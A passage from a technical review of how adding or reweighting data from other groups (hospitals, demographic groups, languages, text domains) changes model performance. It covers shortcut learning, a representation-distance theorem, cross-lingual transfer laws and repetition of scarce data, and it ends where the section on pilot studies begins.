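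Scanning conditions vary along with the patients. *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (2024), a study of abdominal organs, lists both among the reasons medical images differ so much. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2026) tried to separate the two effects in a dataset called MAMA-MIA. Automatic outlines were worse for younger patients even after the researchers accounted for the source of the data, but differences between ethnic groups changed when they combined sources.

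### Skin images

Adding data from another source has sometimes made models worse. Rolf and colleagues trained a model to recognise malignant skin lesions in a collection assembled from several studies. The largest study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and every lesion in it was benign. Removing SONIC shrank the training set by 44% but raised the model's AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

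They also removed each of the other studies in turn. As expected, the model usually did worse on the study they left out. But leaving out studies with few malignant lesions sometimes improved results on studies with many. The researchers suggest that this difference in labels may be partly responsible.

All SONIC images are benign, so a model can reduce its training error on them just by recognising that they come from SONIC. This teaches it little about telling malignant from benign lesions in other datasets.

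### Book reviews and online comments

Rolf, Packer and colleagues found smaller losses in text, and these depended on how much data a group already had. They trained a linear model to predict from the words of a book review whether the reviewer gave five stars, with history and fantasy books as the two groups. They held the number of reviews from one genre fixed, added reviews from the other, and repeated this with ten random samples.

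Reviews from the other genre helped when a genre had few of its own. When it had many, the AUC peaked and then fell slightly as the number of outside reviews grew, so the best training set for a genre sometimes included a moderate number of them.

Rolf, Packer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the same trade-off between random error and bias that arises when averaging pooled data from two groups with different means. If this is right, a more flexible model might avoid the harm by learning both genres' patterns at once. They tested the effect of model size on a different task, detecting toxic online comments, with small versions of the language model BERT. They looked separately at comments about women, men, Christians and Muslims, each time starting with all of the group's comments and adding others at random.

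Larger models generally had a higher AUC, and in some cases the added comments lowered it less. But for comments about women and about Muslims, adding layers sometimes made the drop larger. Increasing model size therefore does not reliably reduce the drop, although these networks were tiny by current standards and the result may not hold for large ones.

### Merged hospital data

Hospitals often pool their records because each has too few patients. In *When More is Less*, Compton and colleagues tested pooling with four collections of chest X-rays from different hospitals and nine labels, such as pneumonia. They trained one model on a single hospital's data and another on that data plus a second hospital's. They did this for each of the 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and each label, which made 108 tasks.

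The researchers divided the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals, and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 tasks (43%), even though the test should have favoured the added data because half of the groups came from that hospital. When they discarded images to keep the training set the same size as before, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of tasks.

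They trace much of the harm to the shortcut described earlier, in which a model uses the hospital as a sign of disease. Disease rates differ widely between hospitals. Fluid in the lungs, for instance, appears in 26% of the images in CheXpert and 1.2% of those in a Spanish collection, PadChest. The hospitals are also easy to tell apart. A network given only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of an X-ray could identify which of four hospitals it came from 73% of the time.

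The shortcut would lead a model to misclassify healthy patients at the hospital with more disease and sick patients at the other hospital. In 37 of the 47 tasks with a loss, accuracy fell for these two groups and rose for the other patients.

The losses tended to be larger when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the first. This may be partly because adding mostly healthy patients makes a model less likely to predict disease, so it misses more sick patients if the cutoff for a positive prediction stays the same. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 16%, which suggests that the cutoff was very poor for some groups. A team could adjust the cutoff after training and keep all the data.

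Compton and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the disease rates matched. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 tasks where merging had hurt, but in 12 of those 45, the merged data still did no better than one hospital's data alone. Balancing worsened results in 26 of the 61 tasks where merging had helped, probably because it discarded data. Balanced merging did worse than using a single hospital in 27% of all tasks, or 16% when dataset size was held fixed.

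Shen and colleagues trained models to predict which intensive care patients would die. They took 1,500 training records from each of 12 American hospitals and measured how adding one hospital's data changed performance at another. With logistic regression, adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. The loss by itself is weak evidence of harm because each test set had only 400 patients. At typical death rates of 5% to 10%, only 20 to 40 of them died, so the AUC is uncertain by several hundredths.

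At hospital 73, a model trained on records from hospital 199 had an AUC 0.06 higher than one trained on local records. Only 1.9% of patients at hospital 73 died, so 1,500 local records would include about 29 deaths, which may be too few to learn from.

The choice of partner hospitals mattered more than the amount of data. For hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three hospitals with the most similar records raised the AUC to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a sample of the same size from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

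A higher AUC did not guarantee better results for every group of patients. Adding data from the three similar hospitals raised the AUC at hospital 199, but accuracy on its worst-off group fell from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, the same method raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues think the fall at hospital 199 was probably due to small group sizes, and the rise at hospital 443 may be just as unreliable.

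### Why the results differ

The face and hospital experiments differ most clearly in whether recognising the source helps a model guess the answer. Hong and colleagues tested pairs of photographs from the same group, so the group gave no clue to whether both showed the same person. When X-rays from different hospitals are merged, a model that recognises the hospital has a strong clue to whether the patient has the disease. Adding people to the same photo collection mainly adds variety, while a new hospital brings its own scanners, patients and labels.

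Some differences in how often labels appear reflect real differences between patients. *Apples-to-Apples* (Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues, 2025) compared the frequency of each disease label in NIH and CheXpert. The rates for fluid in the lungs differed by 21.7 percentage points, and adjusting for age and sex reduced the difference to 14.8 points. Across the labels studied, age and sex explained about 25% to 40% of the differences. Differences in illness severity and labelling practices may account for some of the rest. If two hospitals label the same kind of image differently, matching their disease rates will not make the labels agree.

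Experiments that add outside samples to the training set also measure something different from experiments that keep its size fixed. An added outside sample helps a group whenever its transfer weight is above 0, but one that replaces the group's own sample helps only if the weight is above 1.

In face data, Hong and colleagues found that adding photographs of any group improved performance for every other group. Gwilliam and colleagues replaced a quarter of the people in an all-Asian training set with Caucasian people, and accuracy on Asian faces rose from 66.0% to 71.0%, which requires a transfer weight above 1.

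The X-ray experiments by Weng and colleagues also replaced images instead of adding them. Where the balance of men and women made no difference, images of men may have been about as useful for diagnosing women as images of women were, which would mean a transfer weight near 1. Alternatively, the model may have stopped improving with more data of either kind. A team can distinguish these explanations by varying the total amount of data as well as the mix. More images are worth buying only if performance still improves as the total grows, and under the first explanation the team can choose whichever kind is cheaper.

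Whether adding data from another hospital improves results also depends on the score used. Compton and colleagues cite Zech and colleagues, who found that training on two hospitals improved average accuracy and the AUC across both. Worst-group accuracy can fall at the same time, because a shortcut that improves predictions for most patients still misclassifies some of them.

A group with little data has more to gain from other groups' data, as in the book reviews. In a related result, Hong and colleagues found that the advantage of adding a group's own photographs over adding other groups' shrank as the initial training set grew in VMER and BFW. The collections were too small to show whether other groups' photographs would ever become the more useful addition. Commercial systems can train on billions of images, and the same additions might have different effects at that scale.

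## Predicting when a group's share of the data matters

Predicting which groups' shares of the data affect performance could save a team from training dozens of models. Alloula, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (2025, later revised as *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*). Their method is for fine-tuned models, which are trained on one dataset and then on a second one chosen for the task. According to their latent separation hypothesis, a group's share of the fine-tuning data matters to the extent that the pretrained model represents cases with the same label differently across groups.

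### Representations and the distance between groups

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its internal representation of the input, and the last layer turns that list into a prediction. Two X-rays can have similar representations even if their pixels differ.

Total variation distance measures how much two groups' representations differ. It is the largest gap between the groups in the probability of any set of representations, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose three types of representation make up 50%, 30% and 20% of cases in group A and 30%, 30% and 40% in group B. The largest gap is 20 points, so the distance is 0.2. If both groups were equally common, someone who saw only the representation could guess the group correctly at most 60% of the time.

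The hypothesis compares sick men with sick women and healthy men with healthy women. Otherwise, two groups could look far apart just because disease is more common in one of them.

### The theorem

Suppose the distance between two groups is at most e for each label. A team keeps the representation fixed and trains two last layers on datasets with different group shares. Then, for either group,

difference in group accuracy ≤ 2e + difference in overall accuracy.

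The proof has four steps:

1. The last layer sees only the representation, so the cases of a given label that it gets right form a set of representations. For that label, its success rates on the two groups can therefore differ by at most e.
2. The success rate on both groups together lies between the two, so each group's rate is within e of it.
3. If both groups have the same mix of labels, averaging over the labels puts each group's accuracy within e of overall accuracy.
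4. This holds for both last layers. Their accuracies on one group can therefore differ by at most e for the first, e for the second, and the difference in their overall accuracies.

With e = 0.05 and overall accuracies of 80% and 79%, a group's accuracy can differ by at most 11 points, which is 2e plus the overall difference. A version of the proof has 4e in place of 2e because it gives each label full weight instead of averaging over the labels. If the groups are equally common among the test cases for each label, the limit falls to e plus the overall difference, because each group is then within e/2 of the average.

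The bound is uninformative once e reaches 0.5, since two accuracies cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points. When the distance is small, the bound limits how far a group's accuracy can move, but a large distance does not imply that the accuracy will move. The theorem also requires that changing the group shares leaves the mix of labels unchanged, which was true or nearly true for 10 of the 25 groupings that Alloula and colleagues tested.

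### Colour and digit size

The simplest test used handwritten digits coloured red or green. A small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and the researchers then grouped the images by colour and by whether the digit was low (below 5) or high. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits. The red-green distance was close to the distance between random halves of the data.

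When the researchers reduced the share of either low or high digits in the fine-tuning data, accuracy on that group fell sharply. Changing the share of red or green images made almost no difference, even when one colour was missing. A network that can recognise a green 4 can also recognise a red one, but learning that 2 and 4 are even does not teach it what a 6 looks like. The groups in both comparisons had equal starting accuracy, equal shares of the first training set and equal numbers of even and odd digits, so those factors cannot explain the difference.

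### Results on X-rays, skin images and comments

Alloula and colleagues then tested models that detect fluid around the lungs, malignant skin lesions and toxic comments. They divided each dataset in 5 to 11 ways, including one random split. For each grouping, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. At each step, they fine-tuned three pretrained models on three random draws of the data, which gave nine models.

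The table shows how many points a group's accuracy gained as its share rose from 0% to 100%, estimated with a straight-line fit and averaged over the two groups. Accuracy here is the mean of the accuracies on positive and negative cases.

| Grouping | All layers fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Skin images: source dataset | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Comments: mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
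| Skin images: location of lesion | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| X-rays: frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays: portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| X-rays: age under or over 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| X-rays: sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays: white or non-white | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin images: random split | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The paper's text gives the range as 0 to 14 points, and the upper end is slightly above the highest average in its full results. The random split of the skin images shows that a slope of about 1 point can arise by chance in that dataset. The theorem covers only the last column, where no effect exceeds 2 points.

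The researchers also tested three common explanations, that a group's share matters most when the group was rare in the first training set, had low accuracy to begin with, or had an uneven mix of labels. The link was significant in only three of the nine tests (three explanations in three datasets), two of them in the comments dataset. For example, patients with medical devices visible on their X-rays made up less than a fifth of the first training set, but the model's loss on them barely fell as their share rose.

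*FairLLaVA* (2026), a paper on fairness in vision-language models, also found that group size did not predict performance well. Among patients in the same X-ray collection, the models almost always did best on Black patients, who were less than half as numerous as white patients. But this comparison shows only how well the models did on each group with one dataset, and a larger share of the data could still improve results for a group on which they already do well.

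Distance was a better predictor. Its correlation with the change in loss ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned all layers or trained from scratch, so it explained between about 11% and 86% of the variation between groupings. Skin lesion location was an exception. The distance between lesions on the trunk and on the limbs was similar to that for a random split, yet the share of each had one of the largest effects in the table. The skin dataset has only five groupings, so one exception matters a lot.

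A correlation also doesn't establish causation, so Alloula and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for representing frontal and side views differently. The distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the effect of a view's share on its accuracy fell from 1 point to zero. This is weak evidence that the distance causes the effect, because overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a model that has lost useful features may respond less to any data. Both distances are also too high for the theorem to explain the change.

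### The link to transfer weights

The effective-sample formula helps to explain what these slopes measure. If one sample from the other group is worth t of the group's own, and α is the group's share of n samples, then performance is f(m) with m = αn + t(1 − α)n. Its slope with respect to α is

n (1 − t) f′(m).

The slope is zero if the other group's data is just as useful (t = 1) or if the curve has flattened (f′ = 0). Distance may be a rough guide to 1 − t, but f′ depends on the budget and on how much of the model is being trained. In line with this, sensitivity was slightly higher with smaller fine-tuning sets, and the loss slopes were about ten times steeper for models trained from scratch than for models where only the last layer was trained.

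Distance is also the same in both directions, whereas transfer often is not, as the face experiments showed.

### Two radiology models

Alloula and colleagues also tried the method on two existing models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each pretrained on more than a million images. They used each model to turn X-rays into representations and trained a single new layer on 16,000 of them. The distances were largest for groupings based on how the X-ray was taken, followed by age, sex and ethnicity. They therefore predicted that balancing the data by view or scanning procedure would help most.

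Balancing by view or procedure raised the two groups' average accuracy compared with training on one group alone, while balancing by sex or ethnicity made little difference. The gain was more than 2 points for CheXagent when the researchers trained only the new layer. It was more than 3 points for RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, and also for CheXagent when they adjusted its inner layers with a small set of extra weights, a technique called LoRA.

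These gains are larger than a team would get from balancing an ordinary dataset. They are measured by comparing a 50/50 split with leaving one group out completely, but about 65% of the X-rays in this collection are frontal views, so an ordinary sample already includes plenty of both groups. The gains also depend on the bend in the curves, because if accuracy in both groups rose in a straight line with the group's own share, and at the same rate, every split would give the same average accuracy.

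### Problems with the measured distance

The theorem needs the distance between the groups' complete representations, but in the experiments the researchers reduced each representation to between 2 and 81 main dimensions, measured the distance along each dimension separately and took the average. This average can be far lower than the distance the theorem needs. For example, if the groups follow normal distributions that are 0.10 apart in each of 50 independent dimensions, the average is 0.10, but the distance between the complete representations is about 0.62, which is high enough to make the bound uninformative.

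The difference matters in practice for sex in chest X-rays. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict patients' sex from the representations of RAD-DINO, a close relative of one of the two radiology models. It reached an AUC of 0.997, which requires a distance of at least 0.92 between men and women. Comparing only patients with the same label is unlikely to change this distance much. The theorem therefore allows sex balance to have an effect of any size, and cannot explain why the effect was so small.

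The simplified model of Pan and colleagues suggests an explanation. If a second attribute, such as the background behind a bird, is unrelated to the label in the training data, the best classifier ignores it. Changing how often each value of the attribute appears then has no effect, however far apart the groups are. Similarly, a model may represent a patient's sex clearly without using it to detect fluid around the lungs. Low and high digits differ from these cases because the network needs different features to classify each group.

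If the attribute is linked to the label, the classifier starts to rely on it. In an example where the label and the attribute are equally easy to read, a classifier that ignores the attribute is right 92% of the time in every group. If it gives the attribute half as much weight as the true features, it is right 97% of the time when the attribute agrees with the label and 74% when it conflicts. Pan and colleagues estimate how easy each attribute is to read and use this to calculate which way to shift the shares, while distance between groups indicates only where shares are likely to matter. Their method suits cases that the theorem excludes, where the mix of labels differs between groups.

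Gupta and colleagues also found that performance gaps were not larger where an attribute was encoded more clearly. When they built classifiers on RAD-DINO's early layers, race was hardest to predict but the gaps between groups were largest. This is only indirect evidence about allocation, because they did not vary the groups' shares of the data.

Small groups cause a further problem, because chance differences make them look further apart than they are. To measure the distance along a dimension, Alloula and colleagues sorted the values into 50 bins. For two samples of N cases drawn from the same population, with b equally full bins, the measured distance is on average about

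√(b / (πN)),

although the true distance is zero. With 50 bins, this is 0.06 for 4,000 cases per group but 0.43 for 88. The skin test set had only 175 malignant images, or about 88 in each half of a random split, and even the random halves had a measured distance above 0.25. A team should therefore compare each distance with the one for a random split into groups of the same sizes.

### When the best mix changes with the budget

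A distance measured before fine-tuning cannot show whether the best mix will change as the team buys more data. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) tested this with patients under 60 and patients 60 or over. They fine-tuned EVA-X, a model pretrained on chest X-rays, to detect an enlarged heart, always using 5,000 negative examples. The scores below are average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones, on test patients of all ages.

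| Positive examples | Younger patients only | Older patients only | Mixed ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.643 | 0.538 |
| 500 | 0.670 | 0.655 | 0.654 |

With 100 positive examples, training on older patients alone gave the best result and the mixed set the worst. With 500, the three results were close, and neither single-age set was significantly better than the mixed one. For DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, more positive examples shifted the advantage towards older patients instead of younger ones. The statistical tests account for chance in the choice of test patients but not in training, so some of these changes might disappear with repeated training. More positive examples also changed the mix of labels, so the amount of data was not the only cause.

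### Using the prediction

Alloula and colleagues do not recommend particular shares, arguing that a precise target, such as 40% women and 60% men, would be unreliable because of noise, confounding and differences in how informative the samples are. Their experiments replaced one group's data with another's, so they do not show what happens when a team adds data to an existing set.

Each grouping had only two groups, which can hide differences within each group. A small effect for white and non-white patients does not rule out a larger one for a particular non-white ethnic group. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of groups also matters for correcting bias. The theorem extends to more than two groups if e is the largest distance between any pair, but finer groups have fewer cases, which makes the measured distances noisier.

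A team could misuse a small distance between one group and the others as a reason to collect no data from that group, even though the pretrained models in the main experiments had already seen every group. The team also needs labelled cases from the group to measure that distance.

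## Languages and domains in large language models

The largest measurements of cross-group effects come from language models. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token of text. Researchers compute its loss on held-out text separately for each language or domain, such as computer code or Wikipedia. Each language or domain is therefore a group, and its tokens are the samples. Web text costs little, so the budget is mostly computing time, which limits how many tokens the model can be trained on. For many languages, though, little text exists.

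### A law with transfer between languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 48 languages. They fitted a law that combines the size of the model with an effective sample size for each language k:

L_k = E + A / N^a + B / m_k^b

m_k = S(n_k) + Σ_j t_kj S(n_j) + t_other S(n_other).

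N is the number of parameters, and E is the floor. The function S leaves a token count unchanged until the model has trained on all the available text once, and discounts repeated text after that. The sum covers the three languages that appeared most often alongside k in the training mixtures, each with its own transfer weight. All other languages share one weight.

To see which terms mattered, the researchers fitted simpler versions and tested them on runs they had left out. The table gives R², the share of the variation in loss that each version explained. A negative value means guessing the average loss would have been more accurate.

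| Text counted in m_k | Random runs | Largest models | New mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own language only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| Own language, all others pooled | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Own language, three others weighted separately, the rest pooled | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Pooling the other languages was enough to predict the loss of larger models. Giving each of them a separate weight improved predictions only for new mixtures, which a team has to compare when it chooses an allocation.

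### Which languages help each other

To measure transfer for a pair of languages, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on the target language alone and another on equal amounts of both. The models had 2 billion parameters. They recorded the loss of the first model after 42 billion tokens, then counted how many tokens the second needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed) / (42 billion).

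At a score of 0, the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the other language neither helped nor hurt. At a score of 0.5, it needed 63 billion, of which 31.5 billion were in the target language. The other 31.5 billion replaced 10.5 billion target-language tokens, a transfer weight of 1/3. A score of s corresponds to a weight of s / (2 − s), so a score of −0.5 gives a weight of −0.2.

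Related languages tended to help each other, as with Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages, and French for 16. But on average, language pairs interfered with each other, with a mean score of −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that do not. Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language.

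Most of these scores are estimates. The researchers trained bilingual models for every pair among ten widely used languages, which gave 90 scores, one for each direction of each pair. For the rest of their 38-by-38 matrix, they fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language at a time, recorded how its loss changed on the others, and trained a random forest to convert these changes into scores. The converted scores explained 85% of the variation in the measured ones, but this comparison covered only the ten languages. Urdu and Pashto were not among them, so their scores are extrapolations.

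Transfer was often one-sided. Across all pairs, the correlation between A's effect on B and B's effect on A was −0.11. Languages that share a family and script, such as French and Spanish, helped each other about equally, while Chinese and Farsi did not. Transfer between groups was similarly asymmetric in face recognition models.

An earlier law by He and colleagues assumed that languages help only others in the same family. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models trained on 50% Chinese text. The rest of the text was almost entirely Spanish for one model and almost entirely Japanese for the other. The three languages belong to different families, so the older law predicts the same loss on Chinese for both models. The model trained with Japanese had a much lower loss, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the vocabulary that Japanese shares with Chinese.

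Their own law measures each language's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The value is the average fall in loss when the language is added to each possible combination of the others. For ten languages, an exact calculation would need 1,023 models, so they approximated it from a single training run. Among six languages, the contributions to other languages were almost the same in models with 50 million and 243 million parameters, with a correlation of 0.989. But the law rescales every contribution to a number above 0, so it cannot represent a language that harms performance.

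Model size does affect the amount of harm. Longpre and colleagues found that scores for interfering pairs, such as English and Chinese, moved closer to 0 in larger models, while helpful pairs improved a little. Both results can be true if larger models reduce the harm without changing the ranking of helpful languages.

Text from other languages also becomes less useful as a language's own data grows. Longpre and colleagues found that 2-billion-parameter models had a lower loss at first if they started from a model already trained on many languages. After 144 to 283 billion tokens of the target language, models trained from scratch on that language alone had the lower loss.

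### Adding languages to one model

Adding languages can worsen a model's performance on those it already covers, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it by training on 4 to 50 languages in equal shares. With K languages and n tokens from each, they fitted

L = L_∞ + A K^0.11 / N^a + B K^(−0.04) / n^b.

The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and it grows with K because more languages have to share the same parameters. The third is the loss due to limited data, and it shrinks slightly with K because training on one language improves performance on others. Quadrupling the number of languages while keeping the model size and the data per language fixed raises the second term by 16% and lowers the third by 5%.

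To keep the loss from rising, the team can enlarge the model until K^0.11 / N^a, and with it the second term, returns to its old value. It can also reduce n until the third term returns to its old value. Under the fitted law, training on four times as many languages requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is 32% fewer tokens per language.

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times total tokens, so it rises by a factor of 3.8. Four separate models of the original size, each covering a quarter of the languages, would need four times the original compute. Sharing one model therefore uses only about 4% less compute but nearly a third less text. The reduction in text matters most for languages that have little of it.

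Later results differ on how serious the curse is. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), which studies models that read text as images, adding languages lowered performance on the original four, even though the amount of data for each language stayed fixed. A larger model more than recovered the loss. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that going from 25 to 400 languages barely affected English performance when the amount of English data stayed at 40 billion tokens. Part of the difference may come from how researchers count languages. A language with very little text adds as much to K as one with billions of tokens, but it probably uses much less of the model's capacity.

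The effects of poor data can also be mistaken for a conflict between languages. DatologyAI, a data-curation company, found in *ÜberWeb* (2026) that improving the quality of the English text raised test results in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the result fits the earlier point that noise in one group's data can lower performance for another group.

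### Predicting loss from the mix of domains

Similar laws exist for domains. If h_i is the share of training tokens from domain i, the simpler law in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* is

L = E + 1 / (Σ_i C_i h_i^(γ_i)) + A / N^a + B / D^b,

where D is the total number of tokens and C_i and γ_i describe how useful domain i is for the test text. The shares appear only in the second term, which does not contain N or D. The mixture that minimises the loss is therefore the same for every model size and budget. A second law lets A and B depend on the shares, so the best mixture can change with scale.

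The researchers fitted both laws to text models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then used the laws to predict the loss of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The average error was 1.4% for the simpler law and 1.3% for the other. The simpler law was more accurate in five of the seven domains, but its error on Wikipedia was 4.5%. For models trained on both text and images, the mixtures chosen using each law performed about equally well.

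Other work finds clearer shifts with scale. Besides the reversal between 0.3 and 1.2 billion tokens, Kang and colleagues found that the best mixture at small budgets had large shares of Wikipedia and scientific papers, but the benefit of these domains faded quickly. Broad web text kept lowering the loss, so its best share grew, as their theorem predicts for a domain with a smaller exponent. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best share of knowledge text rose with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fell.

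Kang and colleagues used the shift to project a mixture for 3 billion tokens from experiments with at most 0.6 billion. The projected mixture had an average perplexity of 21.1, against 21.7 for the best competing method. Equal shares needed 30% more tokens to reach 21.7. However, the projected mixture did worse on scientific papers, with a perplexity of 16.6 against 13.1 for equal shares, so a team that gave that domain high priority would have preferred equal shares.

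Mixtures tuned on small models often still work well on larger ones. *Olmix* (2026) reports that mixtures ranked in much the same order on models with more than 15 million parameters as on models with 1 billion. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion. Neither result rules out that the best mixture changes with model size, because experiments on a small model can separate good mixtures from bad ones without identifying the best one. Choosing a slightly wrong mixture often makes the model only a little worse, by under 0.5% in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, but the effect can be much larger when one of the sources is scarce.

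### Repeating scarce text

When a language or domain has no new text left, a team can increase its share only by having the model read the same text again. If the group has U tokens and makes up a share h of a training run of D tokens, the model reads its text

r = hD / U

times. With the same share, a longer run therefore means more repetition.

Apple researchers studied the effect in more than 2,000 training runs. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed a limited amount of German, French, Swahili, mathematical or other text with plentiful general text. They varied the share of the scarce text, its size and the size of the model, up to 805 million parameters. Following earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues, they count r passes over U tokens as

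U (1 + c (1 − e^(−(r−1)/c)))

tokens of new text, where the constant c sets how fast repetition loses its value. ATLAS uses the same function for S, with λ = 1/c. The table shows an invented case with c = 10.

| Passes | Worth in passes of new text | Value of a repeated token at that point, relative to a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 74% |
| 16 | 8.8 | 22% |
| 40 | 10.8 | 2% |

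However long training lasts, the text is never worth more than 11 passes of new text. Repetition therefore flattens the group's curve in two ways. Returns diminish as usual when the effective sample grows, and each token also adds less to that sample. After 16 passes in this example, new text from another group with a transfer weight above 0.22 raises the effective sample more per token than repeating the group's own text. (The law also has a separate penalty for a large share of scarce text, which this comparison leaves out.)

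Sedova and colleagues found that scarce text could be reused 15 to 20 times when mixed with general text. The rule of thumb of about four passes comes from experiments that repeated all the training text. In a mixture, the general text keeps supplying new examples, which delays overfitting, in which the model memorises the repeated text and does worse on new text. With 50 million German tokens available, the best share of German in the training mixture was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one about five times larger. The larger model also trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares correspond to roughly 20 passes over the German text.

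Larger models started to overfit sooner but reached a lower loss before overfitting. The researchers' law does not reproduce overfitting. At a fixed share, its effective sample always grows with further training, so the predicted loss can only fall, while the measured loss eventually rose. The law is still useful for choosing a share. In a typical case, using it to choose the share wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share, while using a law that ignored repetition wasted 88%.

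Adding slightly less suitable text can be better than repeating the most suitable text more times. When Sedova and colleagues trained on the best 1% of a web collection (26 million tokens), the loss after 30 billion training tokens was 2.80. Expanding the selection to the best 10% lowered the loss to 2.33.

When two domains are scarce, giving each a share of the training data proportional to its size means the model trains on both the same number of times. This did better than equal shares when both domains were very small, but worse when they were larger. Choosing the number of passes separately for each domain did better still. The researchers used 35 passes for Wikipedia and 17 for a larger set of scientific papers, both taken from their experiments with one scarce source.

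### Why small trials of scarce text mislead

A small trial run can greatly overestimate the best share of a scarce source, because it ends before repetition becomes a problem. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, combined 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a training budget of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture contained 15% Wikipedia text, or about 5 passes over the articles. In a trial with a sixteenth of the budget, the best mixture was Wikipedia text alone. That mixture required only 2 passes in the trial but would have required 32 at full scale.

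The remedy is to shrink the scarce source along with the budget. When Zhou and colleagues kept only a sixteenth of the articles, the model made as many passes over them in each mixture as at full scale, and the share chosen from the trial was within 10 percentage points of the best one. The method failed for their smallest model. That model did best with about 24 passes at full scale, so the reduced source had too few different articles to learn from. Extrapolating in a straight line from trials at several sizes eventually gave better estimates for the largest model, but those trials used 44% to 94% of the full token budget.

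The best number of passes depends on model size, however. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) always drew 80% of the training tokens from a scarce source of 100 million tokens, so more passes also meant longer training. On mathematical and scientific text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8. With 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 passes in all 12 repetitions of the comparison and needed half the training tokens. The best number was lower than in the Apple experiments, perhaps because only 20% of the text was general.

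A team that trains on a small labelled group can make the same mistake. Suppose it has 1,600 images from one country and plans a trial at a sixteenth of the full training run. If the trial uses all 1,600, it repeats each image far less often than the full run will, so it overestimates how much the country's images will help. Using 100 images keeps the repetition the same, but the trial is useful only if 100 are enough for the model to do clearly better than chance.

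### From languages to demographic groups

Some of these findings do not depend on language and should hold for demographic groups too. Separate transfer weights should matter most when the team considers a mixture unlike those it has tried. There should also be a limit to how many times a small group's data can usefully be repeated. The figure of 15 to 20 passes comes from language models trained mostly on other text, and there is no reason to expect the same number for an image classifier.

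The amount of interference between languages is less likely to carry over to patient groups. Two languages can differ in nearly all their words and in their alphabet, while chest X-rays of men and women show the same organs and diseases. Pairs of demographic groups should therefore have higher transfer weights than most pairs of languages, and adding a group should take up less of the model's capacity than adding a language. When data from one patient group harms performance on another, the cause is more often something a larger model would not necessarily fix, such as unreliable labels or a shortcut that reveals the hospital.

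A language model can also detect the language of a text from the text itself and process each language differently. A classifier's inputs may not indicate which group a person belongs to. The classifier then has to apply the same rule to every group, and conflicts between groups can persist however large the model is.

Finally, all these laws predict loss on text, and a lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* compares two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on a mixture chosen to minimise average loss across the training domains and the other on a mixture chosen to minimise loss on a small set of high-quality text. The first model had the lower average loss but scored 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the second scored 37%. Loss can be an even poorer measure of how well a model serves a demographic group, because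 a language's average loss combines all its speakers and can fall while the model gets worse at understanding a minority dialect.

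## Estimating curves and transfer before buying data

Language model developers can fit these laws to hundreds of training runs on text they already have. But a team that pays for labelled images usually starts with a small pilot sample and must estimate both the group curves and the cross-group effects from it.

### Running the pilot

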